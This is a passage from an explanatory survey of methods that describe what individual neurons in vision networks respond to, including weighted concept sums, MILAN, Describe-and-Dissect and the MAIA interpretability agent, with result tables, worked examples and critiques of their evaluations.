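Here P(c₁ | x) is the probability that concept c₁ is in image x, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. The method reduces each activation map to its average, so s(x) is one number per image.

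They wanted to describe the whole range of activation because weaker activations also matter to the network. They set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most, which is how many CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for only 1.5% of the neuron's total effect on average. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%. Each strongly activating image has more effect than a typical one, but there are far more images that activate the neuron less strongly.

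Descriptions of a neuron's strongest activations can miss some of what it responds to. Neuron 136 has its largest weights for "snowmobile" (2.78), "ski" (2.60) and "sled" (1.97), but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. Earlier methods described only its response to snow-related concepts.

As a simplified, invented example, suppose the method describes a neuron as "3 × ski + 2 × dog", and we test this description on six new images.

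| Image | P(ski) | P(dog) | Predicted activation | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis on a slope | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Skier with a dog | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Dog in the distance | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Beach | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The predictions correlate at 0.98 with the actual activations. "Ski" alone would reach 0.88, because it doesn't account for the dogs. "Ski OR dog" would reach 0.83, because it predicts the same activation for a dog as for skis. The weighted sum's largest error is for the skier with a dog, because it adds the effects of the two concepts in full.

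### Finding the concepts and weights

The method needs a probability for every concept in every probing image. In one version, these are human labels, which are either 0 or 1. For ImageNet, they cover the 1,000 classes and broader categories from WordNet. The other version uses SigLIP and a list of 8,438 concepts, made up of the class labels, Broden's labels and common nouns. It calculates

P(c | x) = σ(a · (t · v) + a · b′),

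where t and v are SigLIP's vectors for the text and the image, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng chose a and b′ so that the probabilities match ImageNet's labels as closely as possible. Human labels thus help to calibrate SigLIP, but a new concept needs no labels of its own. Unlike the softmax in CLIP-Dissect, this formula judges each concept separately.

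The search for a short description then works as follows:

1. Fit weights for all concepts at once on 70% of the images. The fit minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights, which sets most weights to zero.
2. Take the ten concepts with the highest weights. Try adding each of them to the description, fitting the weights again each time.
3. Keep the concept that most improves the correlation on another 10% of the images.
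4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the description has ten concepts or no addition improves the correlation by at least 0.02.

The other 20% of the images are held out for testing. Descriptions of ResNet-50 neurons contained 4.7 concepts on average with SigLIP, while descriptions of neurons in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, contained 1.8. Processing the images with SigLIP takes about 30 minutes, and the search then takes about four seconds per neuron.

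The step-by-step search mainly adapts the number of concepts to the neuron. Keeping the five concepts with the highest weights from step 1 and refitting their weights instead gave the same average correlation with SigLIP (0.38) and a slightly higher one with human labels.

### Simulating the neuron

To score a description, Oikarinen and Weng use it to predict the neuron's activations on the test images, which they call simulation. A larger SigLIP model estimates the probability of each concept in the description, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the predicted activation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. They treat a description from an earlier method as a single concept with a weight of 1. The table shows averages for neurons near the end of each network.

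| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, human labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (scenes) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The SigLIP version roughly doubles CLIP-Dissect's score in most networks, but it still leaves most of the variation unexplained. A correlation of 0.38 explains about 14% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Scores also vary widely. Some neurons in the vision transformers scored above 0.9, but the average in the first block of ResNet-50 was only 0.23, partly because the method ignores where in the image a neuron is active.

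Part of the SigLIP version's lead comes from using related models to write and to score the descriptions. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the scoring model with CLIP, the SigLIP version's score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while the score of the version with human labels fell from 0.29 to 0.25, which roughly halved the lead.

The number of concepts explains only some of the improvement over CLIP-Dissect. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) limited the SigLIP version to one concept per neuron, and it still scored 0.24 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. This advantage probably comes from choosing the concept that best predicts all activations. The word list matters less, since the full method scored 0.36 instead of 0.38 with the 20,000 common English words that CLIP-Dissect uses.

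A stricter test replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the network's loss changes. A score of 1 means the loss on each image stays the same, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always using the neuron's average activation. On ResNet-50, the SigLIP version scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng think better models would improve these scores, but that many neurons have no short description.

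### What formulas and sums can express

Formulas and weighted sums can describe different kinds of behavior.

| The neuron responds to | Logical formula | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs equally | horse OR dog | horse + dog |
| Skis strongly, dogs weakly | Separate formulas for each range | 3 × ski + 2 × dog |
| White dogs only | dog AND white | No exact equivalent |
| Water that isn't blue | water AND NOT blue | No exact equivalent |

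A sum can't require two concepts to occur together. "Dog + white" predicts an activation of 2 for a white dog, but also 1 for a brown dog or a white wall, where a neuron that responds only to white dogs should stay at 0. A negative weight is a poor substitute for AND NOT, because "water − blue" predicts a negative activation for a blue car. The search also tries the concepts with the highest weights first, so it favors concepts that activate a neuron over those that suppress it.

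With an open vocabulary, the user can partly avoid this problem by adding the phrase "white dog" to the list, which SigLIP then scores as a single concept. But the user has to think of the combination beforehand and SigLIP has to recognize it, whereas a search over formulas can find the combination without being given it. Formulas over masks can also require both concepts to apply to the same pixels, while a weighted sum of whole-image scores doesn't distinguish a white dog from a brown dog in front of a white wall.

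Oikarinen and colleagues also used the simulation test to score logical formulas on ResNet-50. Mu and Andreas's formulas scored 0.14. The five formulas per neuron from La Rosa and colleagues, with 15 concepts in total, scored 0.15, less than a weighted sum with a single concept. But these formulas used Broden's concepts, which include few animal species, and the searches had maximized IoU rather than correlation. INVERT is a fairer comparison because it uses ImageNet classes and broader categories, like the version of the weighted sum with human labels. INVERT scored 0.23, and that weighted sum scored 0.29. Some of this gap may also come from the choice of score, because INVERT had maximized AUC. Weighted sums limited to one concept also ranked first in a crowdsourced comparison that included no logical formulas.

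A short formula that joins concepts with OR is the easiest description to read, since "horse OR dog" means the same in ordinary language. Formulas are harder to follow when they combine AND, OR and NOT in brackets, or when a neuron has five formulas. In a weighted sum, the order of the concepts gives a quick idea of which matter most, but the exact numbers are easy to misread. With human labels, one ResNet-50 neuron has the description "2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47". With SigLIP, its description is "4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument + 0.44".

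Both descriptions include crustaceans and wind instruments, but the second makes the response to wind instruments look almost three times as strong. The weights depend on the probabilities they multiply, and SigLIP's probabilities differ from human labels. Overlapping concepts also make the weights harder to interpret. A lobster can count as both seafood and a crustacean, so the second description may predict an activation of up to 8.27 for it. Neither weight alone gives the neuron's response to lobsters.

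## Writing descriptions from the images that activate a neuron most

One neuron in a scene classifier responds to grass only near animals. The label "grass" is too broad for it, and the formula "grass AND animal" fails because hardly any pixel has both labels. MILAN, a method that writes free text instead of choosing from a list, gave the neuron a description that fits, "grass around animals". Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Both MILAN and the later method Describe-and-Dissect start from a neuron's top-activating images and describe what those images have in common.

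### Sixty thousand human descriptions

For each neuron, MILAN takes 15 top-activating images, each with a mask marking the regions where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%. The description has to cover what the 15 regions have in common, whereas an ordinary caption describes a single photograph. Hernandez and colleagues found no suitable collection of captions, so they made one, MILANNOTATIONS, from the neurons of seven models.

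| Model | Type | Neurons, trained on ImageNet | Neurons, trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifier | 1,152 | 1,376 |
| ResNet-152 | Classifier | 3,904 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | Image generator | 3,744 | 4,992 |
| DINO | Vision transformer trained without labels | 1,200 | – |

Three crowd workers described each of these 20,272 neurons, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. Each worker saw the neuron's 15 images with the active regions highlighted and summarized everything inside those regions in one sentence.

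The workers often disagreed. For one ResNet-152 neuron, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts and counts synonyms as partial matches. Identical texts score 1, but two people's descriptions of the same neuron scored only 0.17 to 0.27 on average, depending on the vision model.

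### The captioner and the text model

MILAN trains two models on these descriptions. The captioner estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the masked regions E with the text d. It uses a ResNet-101 to turn each image into a list of features from both early and late layers, so that colors and edges count as much as objects. It keeps mainly the features inside the mask. A recurrent network then writes the description word by word, giving some of the 15 images more weight than others at each step.

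The other model is trained only on the text of the descriptions and takes no images as input. It estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the description d, regardless of the neuron.

Choosing the text with the highest p(d | E) would give a description that is often accurate but too general, because people tend to write such descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues mention an AlexNet neuron that people described as "text", although it responds specifically to text on screens. MILAN therefore looks for the text with the highest value of

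log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

With λ = 1, this is the pointwise mutual information between the text and the images, which measures how much more likely the text becomes when the describer is given the images. CLIP-Dissect subtracts a similar term, but its probabilities come from CLIP. The three candidate descriptions below for the screen neuron use invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Description | p(d \| E) | p(d) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
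|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | 0.020 | 0.010 | **−3.91** | −2.99 | 0.69 |
| text on screens | 0.015 | 0.0005 | −4.20 | **−2.68** | 3.40 |
| green text on an old computer screen | 0.0004 | 0.000001 | −7.82 | −5.06 | **5.99** |

Without the second term, "text" scores highest because people would write it slightly more often for these images. But people would also write "text" for many other neurons, and subtracting a fifth of log p(d) is enough to put "text on screens" ahead. At full weight, the term favors rare phrases so strongly that the most elaborate one scores highest, although hardly anyone would use it for these images. It also penalizes common words such as "the", which makes the descriptions ungrammatical. Hernandez and colleagues use λ = 0.2.

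At that weight, the penalty for vagueness is mild. A phrase that is half as likely as its rival given the images must be more than 32 times as rare in general to score higher. MILAN also can't score every possible string, so it uses beam search to collect 50 texts with high probability under the captioner and applies the formula only to those. A specific phrase to which the captioner assigns low probability is therefore never scored.

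### Agreement with people and transfer to new networks

To test MILAN on an unfamiliar network, the researchers trained it on the descriptions for six networks and compared its output for the seventh with the human descriptions. The table shows average BERTScores.

| Held-out network | Formulas (Mu and Andreas) | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
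| AlexNet, Places | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Subtracting the second term raised agreement in all four networks, so the subtraction does more than make the text longer or stranger. The lead over the older methods is harder to interpret because BERTScore compares wording, and a logical formula doesn't resemble a human sentence even when it describes the neuron correctly.

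MILAN's descriptions also seem to agree with people's descriptions better than people agree with each other, if the researchers calculated both figures in the same way. A general description can do this because it is fairly close to all three human answers. MILAN's descriptions are plainer than people's, averaging 2.7 words instead of 4.5 and using about 1,000 different words instead of 4,600.

Further tests varied what MILAN had seen in training.

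| Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of one network's neurons | The other 10% | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| Models trained on ImageNet | Models trained on Places | 0.30 |
| Models trained on Places | Models trained on ImageNet | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | Image generators | 0.34 |
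| Image generators | Classifiers | 0.27 |

MILAN handled a new architecture about as well as a new dataset, and it did no worse on the transformer than on AlexNet. It did worst when it was trained on image generators and then used to describe classifiers. Hernandez and colleagues call these experiments a sanity check rather than evidence that the descriptions are useful.

MILAN's descriptions sometimes fail. It described a neuron that responds to brass instruments and other yellow or green things as "noodle dishes". People had described one neuron in an image generator as "sea life", but MILAN described it as "similar color patterns". For a transformer neuron that responds to the crowd at sports events, it generated "athletes", which describes the part of the picture outside the mask.

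### Three uses of the descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues put more emphasis on how they could use the descriptions. In one experiment, they described every neuron of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, sorted the neurons by a property of their descriptions and removed them 2% at a time. Accuracy fell quickly when they started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, such as words for colors and spatial relations. It fell more slowly than with random removal when they started with neurons whose descriptions combined very different words, like "animals" and "vehicles".

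The neurons' positions may explain part of this. Neurons described with adjectives are most common in early layers, which all later layers depend on, while neurons with mixed descriptions are most common in late layers. Comparing neurons within one layer would separate the effect of position from the effect of description type.

The researchers also tried to show that the mixed neurons cause mistakes. They pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, and the network predicted "amphibian". In ImageNet, that class contains amphibious vehicles, so the network did not confuse vehicles with animals, although the researchers present "amphibian" as an animal.

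Hernandez and colleagues also used the descriptions to audit models for privacy. Some researchers blur the faces in ImageNet before training so that models learn less about people. Hernandez and colleagues described neurons in 12 models trained on blurred images and in the same architectures trained on ordinary images. They searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then inspected the matching neurons by hand. They found 213 face neurons in the models trained on ordinary images and 142 in those trained on blurred images. Some of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces, though not exclusively.

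Blurring reduced the number of face neurons by a third but didn't eliminate them. This finding is fairly secure because the manual check would catch any neuron that MILAN wrongly described as a face neuron. The counts are minimums, since the search misses any face neuron that MILAN described in other words.

For the third use, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and gave it a shortcut by writing the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. In the test images, the name in the corner was random. The network reached 58.8% accuracy on these, against 69.9% on images without the misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned "text", "word" or "letter" for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined.

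The researchers removed these text neurons one by one, starting with those that mattered least to accuracy on ordinary validation images. Removing 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Applying the same ordering to all neurons, not just text neurons, raised it by less than one point, so the descriptions added information about which neurons to remove.

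However, the researchers picked the number 13 by looking at the test results. When they used only validation images to decide when to stop, they removed 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points, or 31 more correct answers on the 1,000 test images.

### Describe-and-Dissect

MILAN can't be much better than its training data, and improving it means collecting more descriptions. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Describe-and-Dissect*, avoided training altogether by connecting three general-purpose models. BLIP writes captions, GPT-3.5 Turbo summarizes them, and Stable Diffusion generates images to test the summaries. The method works as follows:

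1. Find the most active regions in the top-activating images, cut them out as rectangles and add these crops to the probing dataset.
2. Record the neuron's average activation on the crops as well as the whole images, and keep those with the highest values.
3. Caption each of them with BLIP.
4. Have GPT-3.5 Turbo shorten the captions and then state, in one to five words, what most of them have in common. Repeat this to get five candidates.
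5. Generate ten images for each candidate, show all 50 to the network and choose a candidate based on how strongly its images activate the neuron.

The prompt for step 4 includes two worked examples. In one, the captions mention a red tractor, a red ottoman, a red dress, a red car and a red spool of cable, and the answer is "red-themed scenes". The instruction to cover most of the captions rather than all lets the language model ignore a bad caption or a second concept that appears in only a few images.

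To make the choice in step 5, the method ranks the 50 generated images by how strongly they activate the neuron, with the strongest ranked 1. For each candidate, it squares the ranks of the five best images and averages the squares. The candidate with the lowest average gets 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0. The method then multiplies each candidate's points by the average CLIP similarity between its generated images and the original top-activating ones.

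Suppose that the images for "red fabric" take ranks 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, and those for "festive settings" take ranks 3, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The averages of the squared ranks are 25.4 and 51.6, so "red fabric" gets 4 points and "festive settings" gets 3. If their similarities are 0.60 and 0.70, multiplying points by similarity gives scores of 2.4 and 2.1, and "red fabric" wins. "Festive settings" would need a similarity above 0.80 to win.

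Step 5 tests the neuron experimentally, which MILAN does not do, and can reveal that a description fits the probing images only by coincidence. But it only compares the five candidates with each other, so it selects one even if none is right.

### Ratings by crowd workers

Bai and colleagues had crowd workers compare the method with three older ones on 800 neurons of a ResNet-50 and 200 of a ResNet-18. Three workers judged each neuron. Each worker saw the neuron's ten top-activating images, rated from 1 to 5 whether each of four descriptions fitted most of them, and then picked the best description. The researchers discarded responses in which the pick wasn't among the worker's highest-rated descriptions, which left about three quarters of the 3,000 responses. These are the average ratings for the ResNet-50, from *Describe-and-Dissect*.

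| Layer | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 | 3.63 | 4.16 |
| 2 | 3.14 | 3.12 | 3.55 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 2.96 | 3.66 | 4.14 |
| 4 | 2.97 | 3.34 | 3.82 | 4.21 |

Workers picked Describe-and-Dissect as best 51% of the time and CLIP-Dissect 23% of the time. The results for the ResNet-18 were similar, at 55% and 19%.

Describe-and-Dissect's lead is large and consistent, but the question put to workers favors it. They judged whether a description fits ten images, and Describe-and-Dissect works by summarizing images of this kind. They did not see how the neuron responds to other images or which regions of the ten were active. MILAN was at a further disadvantage because its training data showed the images with the highest peak activation, whereas the workers saw those with the highest average activation. Bai and colleagues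 themselves advise treating such comparisons with caution.

Two other tests don't depend on raters. One uses the output neurons of a ResNet-50, whose class names are known. The similarity between description and class name, measured with a language model's text vectors, averaged 0.46 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.28 for MILAN. CLIP-Dissect had reached 0.53, apparently on the same measure, with a list of 20,000 common words. Free-form descriptions seem to offer no advantage over choosing from a long list when the right answer is a plain noun.

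The other test measures whether a description helps to find a useful neuron. For each class in CIFAR-10, the researchers picked the late-layer neuron whose description was closest to the class name and measured how well its activation separated that class from the others. The average AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.70 with Describe-and-Dissect and 0.59 with MILAN. The results for CIFAR-100 were 0.74 and 0.65. This is better evidence than the ratings because it depends on a neuron's response to a whole dataset rather than to ten pictures.

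### Which steps matter

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, the 2025 journal version, reports the effects of changing one step at a time.

| Change | Measure | Original method | Changed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the first candidate and skip the generated images | Human rating, 200 neurons | 3.97 | 3.84 |
| Caption each image with one of 20,000 words | Similarity to class name, 1,000 output neurons | 0.46 | 0.45 |
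| Summarize with GPT-4 Turbo | Similarity to class name, 26 output neurons | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Summarize with LLaMA 2 | Similarity to class name, 26 output neurons | 0.14 | 0.47 |

Testing the candidates on generated images improved the ratings only slightly, and not at all in the first layer. In one case, it replaced the uninformative label "visual elements" with "colorful festive settings". The ratings probably understate the value of this test, because the raters saw only top-activating images and the test is meant to catch descriptions that fail on other images. The exact scoring rule hardly matters, since ranking the candidates by their average rank got a rating of 3.95, against 3.93 for the more complicated score.

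The experiment is weak evidence that a better summarizer helps, even though similarity appears to triple with stronger language models in the last two rows. The original method scored 0.14 on these 26 neurons but averaged 0.46 over all 1,000 output neurons, about the same as the newer models achieved on the 26. The 0.14 therefore looks like the result of an unlucky sample or a bad run. The researchers also replaced both BLIP and GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o, which takes images directly. They report similar labels in many examples and worse ones in some, but give no overall score. All of these models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a current multimodal model would help.

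Some form of summarizing is necessary. Without it, the candidate descriptions were captions of single images, and a neuron that responds to the color orange was described as "pile of oranges".

The whole procedure takes about 39 seconds per neuron on a Tesla V100 graphics processor, or 22 hours for a layer of 2,048 neurons, and is far slower than CLIP-Dissect.

### Two neurons, four methods

Bai and colleagues print the labels from all four methods side by side. These two neurons come from a ResNet-50 probed with CIFAR-100 images.

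| Method | Neuron 223, layer 1 | Neuron 311, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | veined | striped |
| CLIP-Dissect | green | wicker |
| MILAN | neon green | brighter areas in objects |
| Describe-and-Dissect | green-themed imagery | animal and human portraits |

For neuron 223, three methods give descriptions that mention green, and Network Dissection names a texture that green leaves often have. The three methods rely on different models, so their agreement is reassuring. However, "green-themed imagery" is no more informative than "green", and it suggests a theme when the neuron probably responds only to the color.

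No single pattern obviously explains all four labels for neuron 311, although "striped" and "wicker" are both textures and a face can contain bright areas. The longest and most natural description is no better supported than the others. Choosing between them would require showing the model images of a wicker basket, a striped shirt and a portrait, and recording which ones activate the neuron.

### What free text can express

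Free text is most useful for spatial relations. Besides "grass around animals", MILAN produced "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". The project page of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* shows a neuron that responds to horizontal lines along the lower edge of objects. Three people independently described another neuron as responding to pairs of things side by side. AND, OR and NOT can't express "next to", "around" or "along the lower edge", and a list of labels would need a separate entry for each combination of relation and object.

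Free-form text can also name parts that nobody annotated, such as the "upper portion of animal legs", and features that several things share. For example, a writer can put "vertical rails" for a neuron that Mu and Andreas's method could only describe as "cradle OR bus OR fire escape".

Free-form descriptions can be ambiguous. The MILAN project page describes one neuron as responding to "birds and poles", which could mean birds sitting on poles, or birds in some images and poles in others. In a logical formula, the first would be an AND and the second an OR, and only the OR would predict a response to a bird in flight with no pole in view. Words such as "themed", "scenes" and "settings" are even vaguer, since almost any colorful photograph might count as a festive setting.

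### Context, masks and crops

Top-activating images usually share more than the pattern that activates the neuron. If a neuron responds to grass and most of its top images show dogs on lawns, a captioner will mention the dogs, and so will the summary. Later work has measured this bias towards context in sparse autoencoder features. FALCON had already tried to counter it with near misses, which are similar images that don't strongly activate the neuron. MILAN and the captioning steps of Describe-and-Dissect don't use near misses, so they rely on showing the captioner the right part of the picture.

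MILAN computes features on the whole image before it applies the mask, so the features inside the mask still carry some information about the surroundings. This is probably how it could describe grass as being "around animals", and it may also be why it described the crowd as "athletes". The method cannot determine whether the surroundings affect the neuron's activation.

Describe-and-Dissect uses crops because BLIP captions everything in a picture. Bai and colleagues show several neurons for which cropping removed irrelevant objects from the description. But for one neuron in layer 3, which responds to small details of dogs, the crops were so tight that BLIP described things that weren't there. "Canine" was recognizable only from the two uncropped images among the neuron's top images. The researchers therefore keep whole images in the probing dataset alongside the crops.

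Another of their examples shows how hard it is to choose the right amount of context. For neuron 64 in layer 1, the crops suggested "blue", while the whole images suggested "aquatic". Bai and colleagues prefer "aquatic" as more nuanced, but "blue" is more likely to be correct, because a neuron in the first block of a ResNet-50 receives input from only a small patch around each position, which is enough to detect blue but rarely enough to recognize the sea. The whole images probably introduced the error that the crops were meant to prevent. Testing the neuron on pictures of blue cars and blue walls would show whether it responds to blue without water.

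The method adds to the problem by ranking images by their average activation, because a crop that is mostly active region tends to have a higher average than the photograph it came from. Crops can therefore displace whole images, and several crops from one photograph may take the places of other photographs. Networks also usually enlarge a crop to their standard input size, so a texture that activated the neuron at its original scale may activate it quite differently in the crop.

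### Vague summaries

A general phrase fits almost any set of images, and the usual ways of scoring free text can give it a high score. Bai and colleagues showed this with 103 neurons from MILANNOTATIONS for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. They compared the human descriptions with each method's output and with the output of a dummy method that describes every neuron as "depictions".

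| Source of the description | Similarity by CLIP | Similarity by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 |
| "Depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 |
| Another person | 0.788 | 0.122 |

The single word "depictions" beat every method on both of these measures. On the second, it resembled people's descriptions twice as closely as another person's description did. Bai and colleagues conclude that nobody should use MILANNOTATIONS to rank methods. "Depictions" also came first on BERTScore, the measure behind MILAN's main results, narrowly ahead of Describe-and-Dissect and MILAN. This casts doubt on those results too, because they rely on the same disputed human descriptions.

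It also suggests that MILAN learned from vague examples, which would explain why its descriptions did little to help find a neuron for a given class. Mutual information only partly compensates, because it can favor a more specific phrase only if the captioner generates one.

Describe-and-Dissect has no term that penalizes common phrases. The researchers found that it tends to give vague labels such as "patterned items" when a neuron is polysemantic or has no clear theme. A variant that returns several candidates reduces the problem if the candidates differ enough. Vague labels are harder to spot here than with a fixed list, because their wording varies slightly and each one seems like a finding.

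### No list to check against

A method that chooses from a list of labels can score how well the best label fits and how much better it fits than the second best. If every score is low, the user knows that nothing on the list fits. A language model always returns a fluent phrase, even for neurons with no pattern to describe.

An application in the journal version probably shows this happening. Bai and colleagues described the neurons in the last block of a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land cover. Of the 2,048 neurons, 42% got fishing-related labels. Removing them all left the accuracy at exactly 95.26%, with no change in any class. Bai and colleagues conclude that the fishing neurons are irrelevant to the task. A simpler explanation is that these 850 or so neurons are never active. Their "top-activating" images would then be an arbitrary selection, much the same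 for each neuron, and "fishing" would describe that selection.

Another 30% of the neurons had labels with "pink" or "purple". Removing these lowered accuracy to 24.33%, which the researchers take as a sign that the network depends on colors unrelated to land cover. But if the fishing neurons do nothing, the pink and purple ones make up about half of the rest, and removing half of the working neurons could ruin a network whatever they respond to. The experiment would need to compare this with removing the same number of random working neurons. Checking whether each neuron is ever active before describing it would have prevented the problem with the fishing neurons.

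Free text also has no natural measure of error. For one neuron that seems to respond to animal ears, Describe-and-Dissect missed the ears and added that the animals were resting. Nothing in the description reveals the omission or the invented detail. The text can also vary between runs, because the language model can produce different descriptions from the same captions.

A newer version of this method comes closer to properly testing the descriptions. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies it to neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, using a model that predicts each neuron's response to an image. Gemini 3.0 Pro describes the 15 images that activate a neuron most and, separately, the 15 that activate it least. An image generator then makes new pictures from each description. The researchers test whether these pictures activate the neuron more strongly than 95% of natural images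 do, rather than which of several candidates does best. The pictures passed this test for over 96% of the 643 neurons, while randomly drawn photographs passed for only 10%.

A description that fails this test is wrong or incomplete, even if it was the best one available. Passing is weaker evidence that a description is correct, because the generated pictures also contain things the description doesn't mention. For example, "zebra" would pass for a neuron that responds to stripes.

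## Revising a description by running experiments on the neuron

MAIA and LINE generate images, measure a neuron's response to them, and use the results to write new descriptions. For example, if a neuron's top-activating images all show dogs on lawns, these methods can test it with images of a dog on a beach and a lawn without a dog, then revise the description. Describe-and-Dissect also generates images, but uses them only to choose among descriptions it has already written.

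### MAIA's tools

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced MAIA in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. An agent is a language model that can write and run programs and then act on the results. MAIA's language model is GPT-4V, a multimodal model that OpenAI released in 2023. Its programs can show any image to the neuron and get back the neuron's highest activation, along with a copy of the image with everything but the most active region darkened. They can also use these tools:

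| Tool | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | Finds the 15 images that activate the neuron most | ImageNet validation images |
| Generation | Makes an image from a written prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Editing | Changes an image according to an instruction | InstructPix2Pix |
| Description | Describes the active region of each image | A separate copy of GPT-4V |
| Summary | States what a group of images has in common | A separate copy of GPT-4V |
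| Log | Saves results for later experiments | – |

The separate copy of GPT-4V has no access to the current hypotheses. The researchers added this copy to limit confirmation bias, because a model that has already proposed "bow ties" may report them too readily in an unclear picture.

### Hypothesis, program and result

MAIA usually starts with the top-activating images. It then lists several hypotheses, both general and specific, and writes a short Python program to test them. The activations and images from that program go back to GPT-4V, which revises the hypotheses and writes the next program. When the results seem conclusive, MAIA returns a description and a short label. If the neuron responds to several unrelated things, MAIA is instructed to list all of them, joined with OR.

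Rott Shaham and colleagues mention testing a bow tie on a pet and on a child. This trace builds on that idea, and its activations are invented.

| Round | Experiment | Activation | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the top-activating images | 7 to 9, mostly pets in bow ties | "dressed-up pets" or "bow ties" |
| 2 | Generate a dog in a bow tie, a child in a bow tie and a dog in a sweater | 8.1, 7.9 and 1.2 | "bow ties" |
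| 3 | Edit the first dog, replacing its bow tie with a scarf | Falls from 8.1 to 1.5 | "bow ties" |
| 4 | Generate a gift with a ribbon bow and a man in a necktie | 7.2 and 1.0 | "bows made of fabric or ribbon" |

A method that only described the top images would probably return "pets in bow ties". Round 2 shows that the pet isn't necessary. Round 3 is the most controlled experiment because the edit should leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Round 4 shows that "bow ties" was too narrow, which more photographs of bow ties could not have revealed.

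The log also lets someone else check which images support the final description. The website of MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that developed MAIA, links to a tool for browsing MAIA's experiments.

### Predicting the responses of real neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN on 100 neurons from each of three networks. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of these neurons, using the same tools as MAIA. They needed a median of 7 interactions per neuron and up to 39 for difficult ones.

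The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations on new images. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. Each neuron had three descriptions, which gave 42 prompts. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it worst. An image generator turned the prompts into pictures, and the researchers measured the neuron's activation on each.

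The table shows average activations on images that fit the description, with averages on unrelated images in brackets. The averages come from the published results for each layer, because the overall averages printed for DINO don't match the per-layer results.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 (1.42) | 3.50 (1.33) | 4.03 (1.34) |
| DINO, a vision transformer | 1.03 (−0.32) | 1.93 (−0.22) | 2.75 (−0.55) |
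| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 2.80 (1.74) | 3.41 (1.75) | 3.30 (1.88) |

MAIA's descriptions led to stronger activations than MILAN's in all three networks. The experts' descriptions did even better in two of them and about as well as MAIA's in CLIP, though the experts' figures cover fewer neurons.

MAIA's lead comes mostly from late layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, its fitting images scored 7.10 on average, against 5.41 for MILAN. In the first block, MAIA's fitting images scored 0.78 and its unrelated ones 0.69, so its descriptions had almost no predictive value. With the experts' descriptions, fitting images scored even lower than unrelated ones there, at 0.46 against 0.64. The colors, edges and simple textures that activate such early neurons appear in most generated scenes regardless of the prompt.

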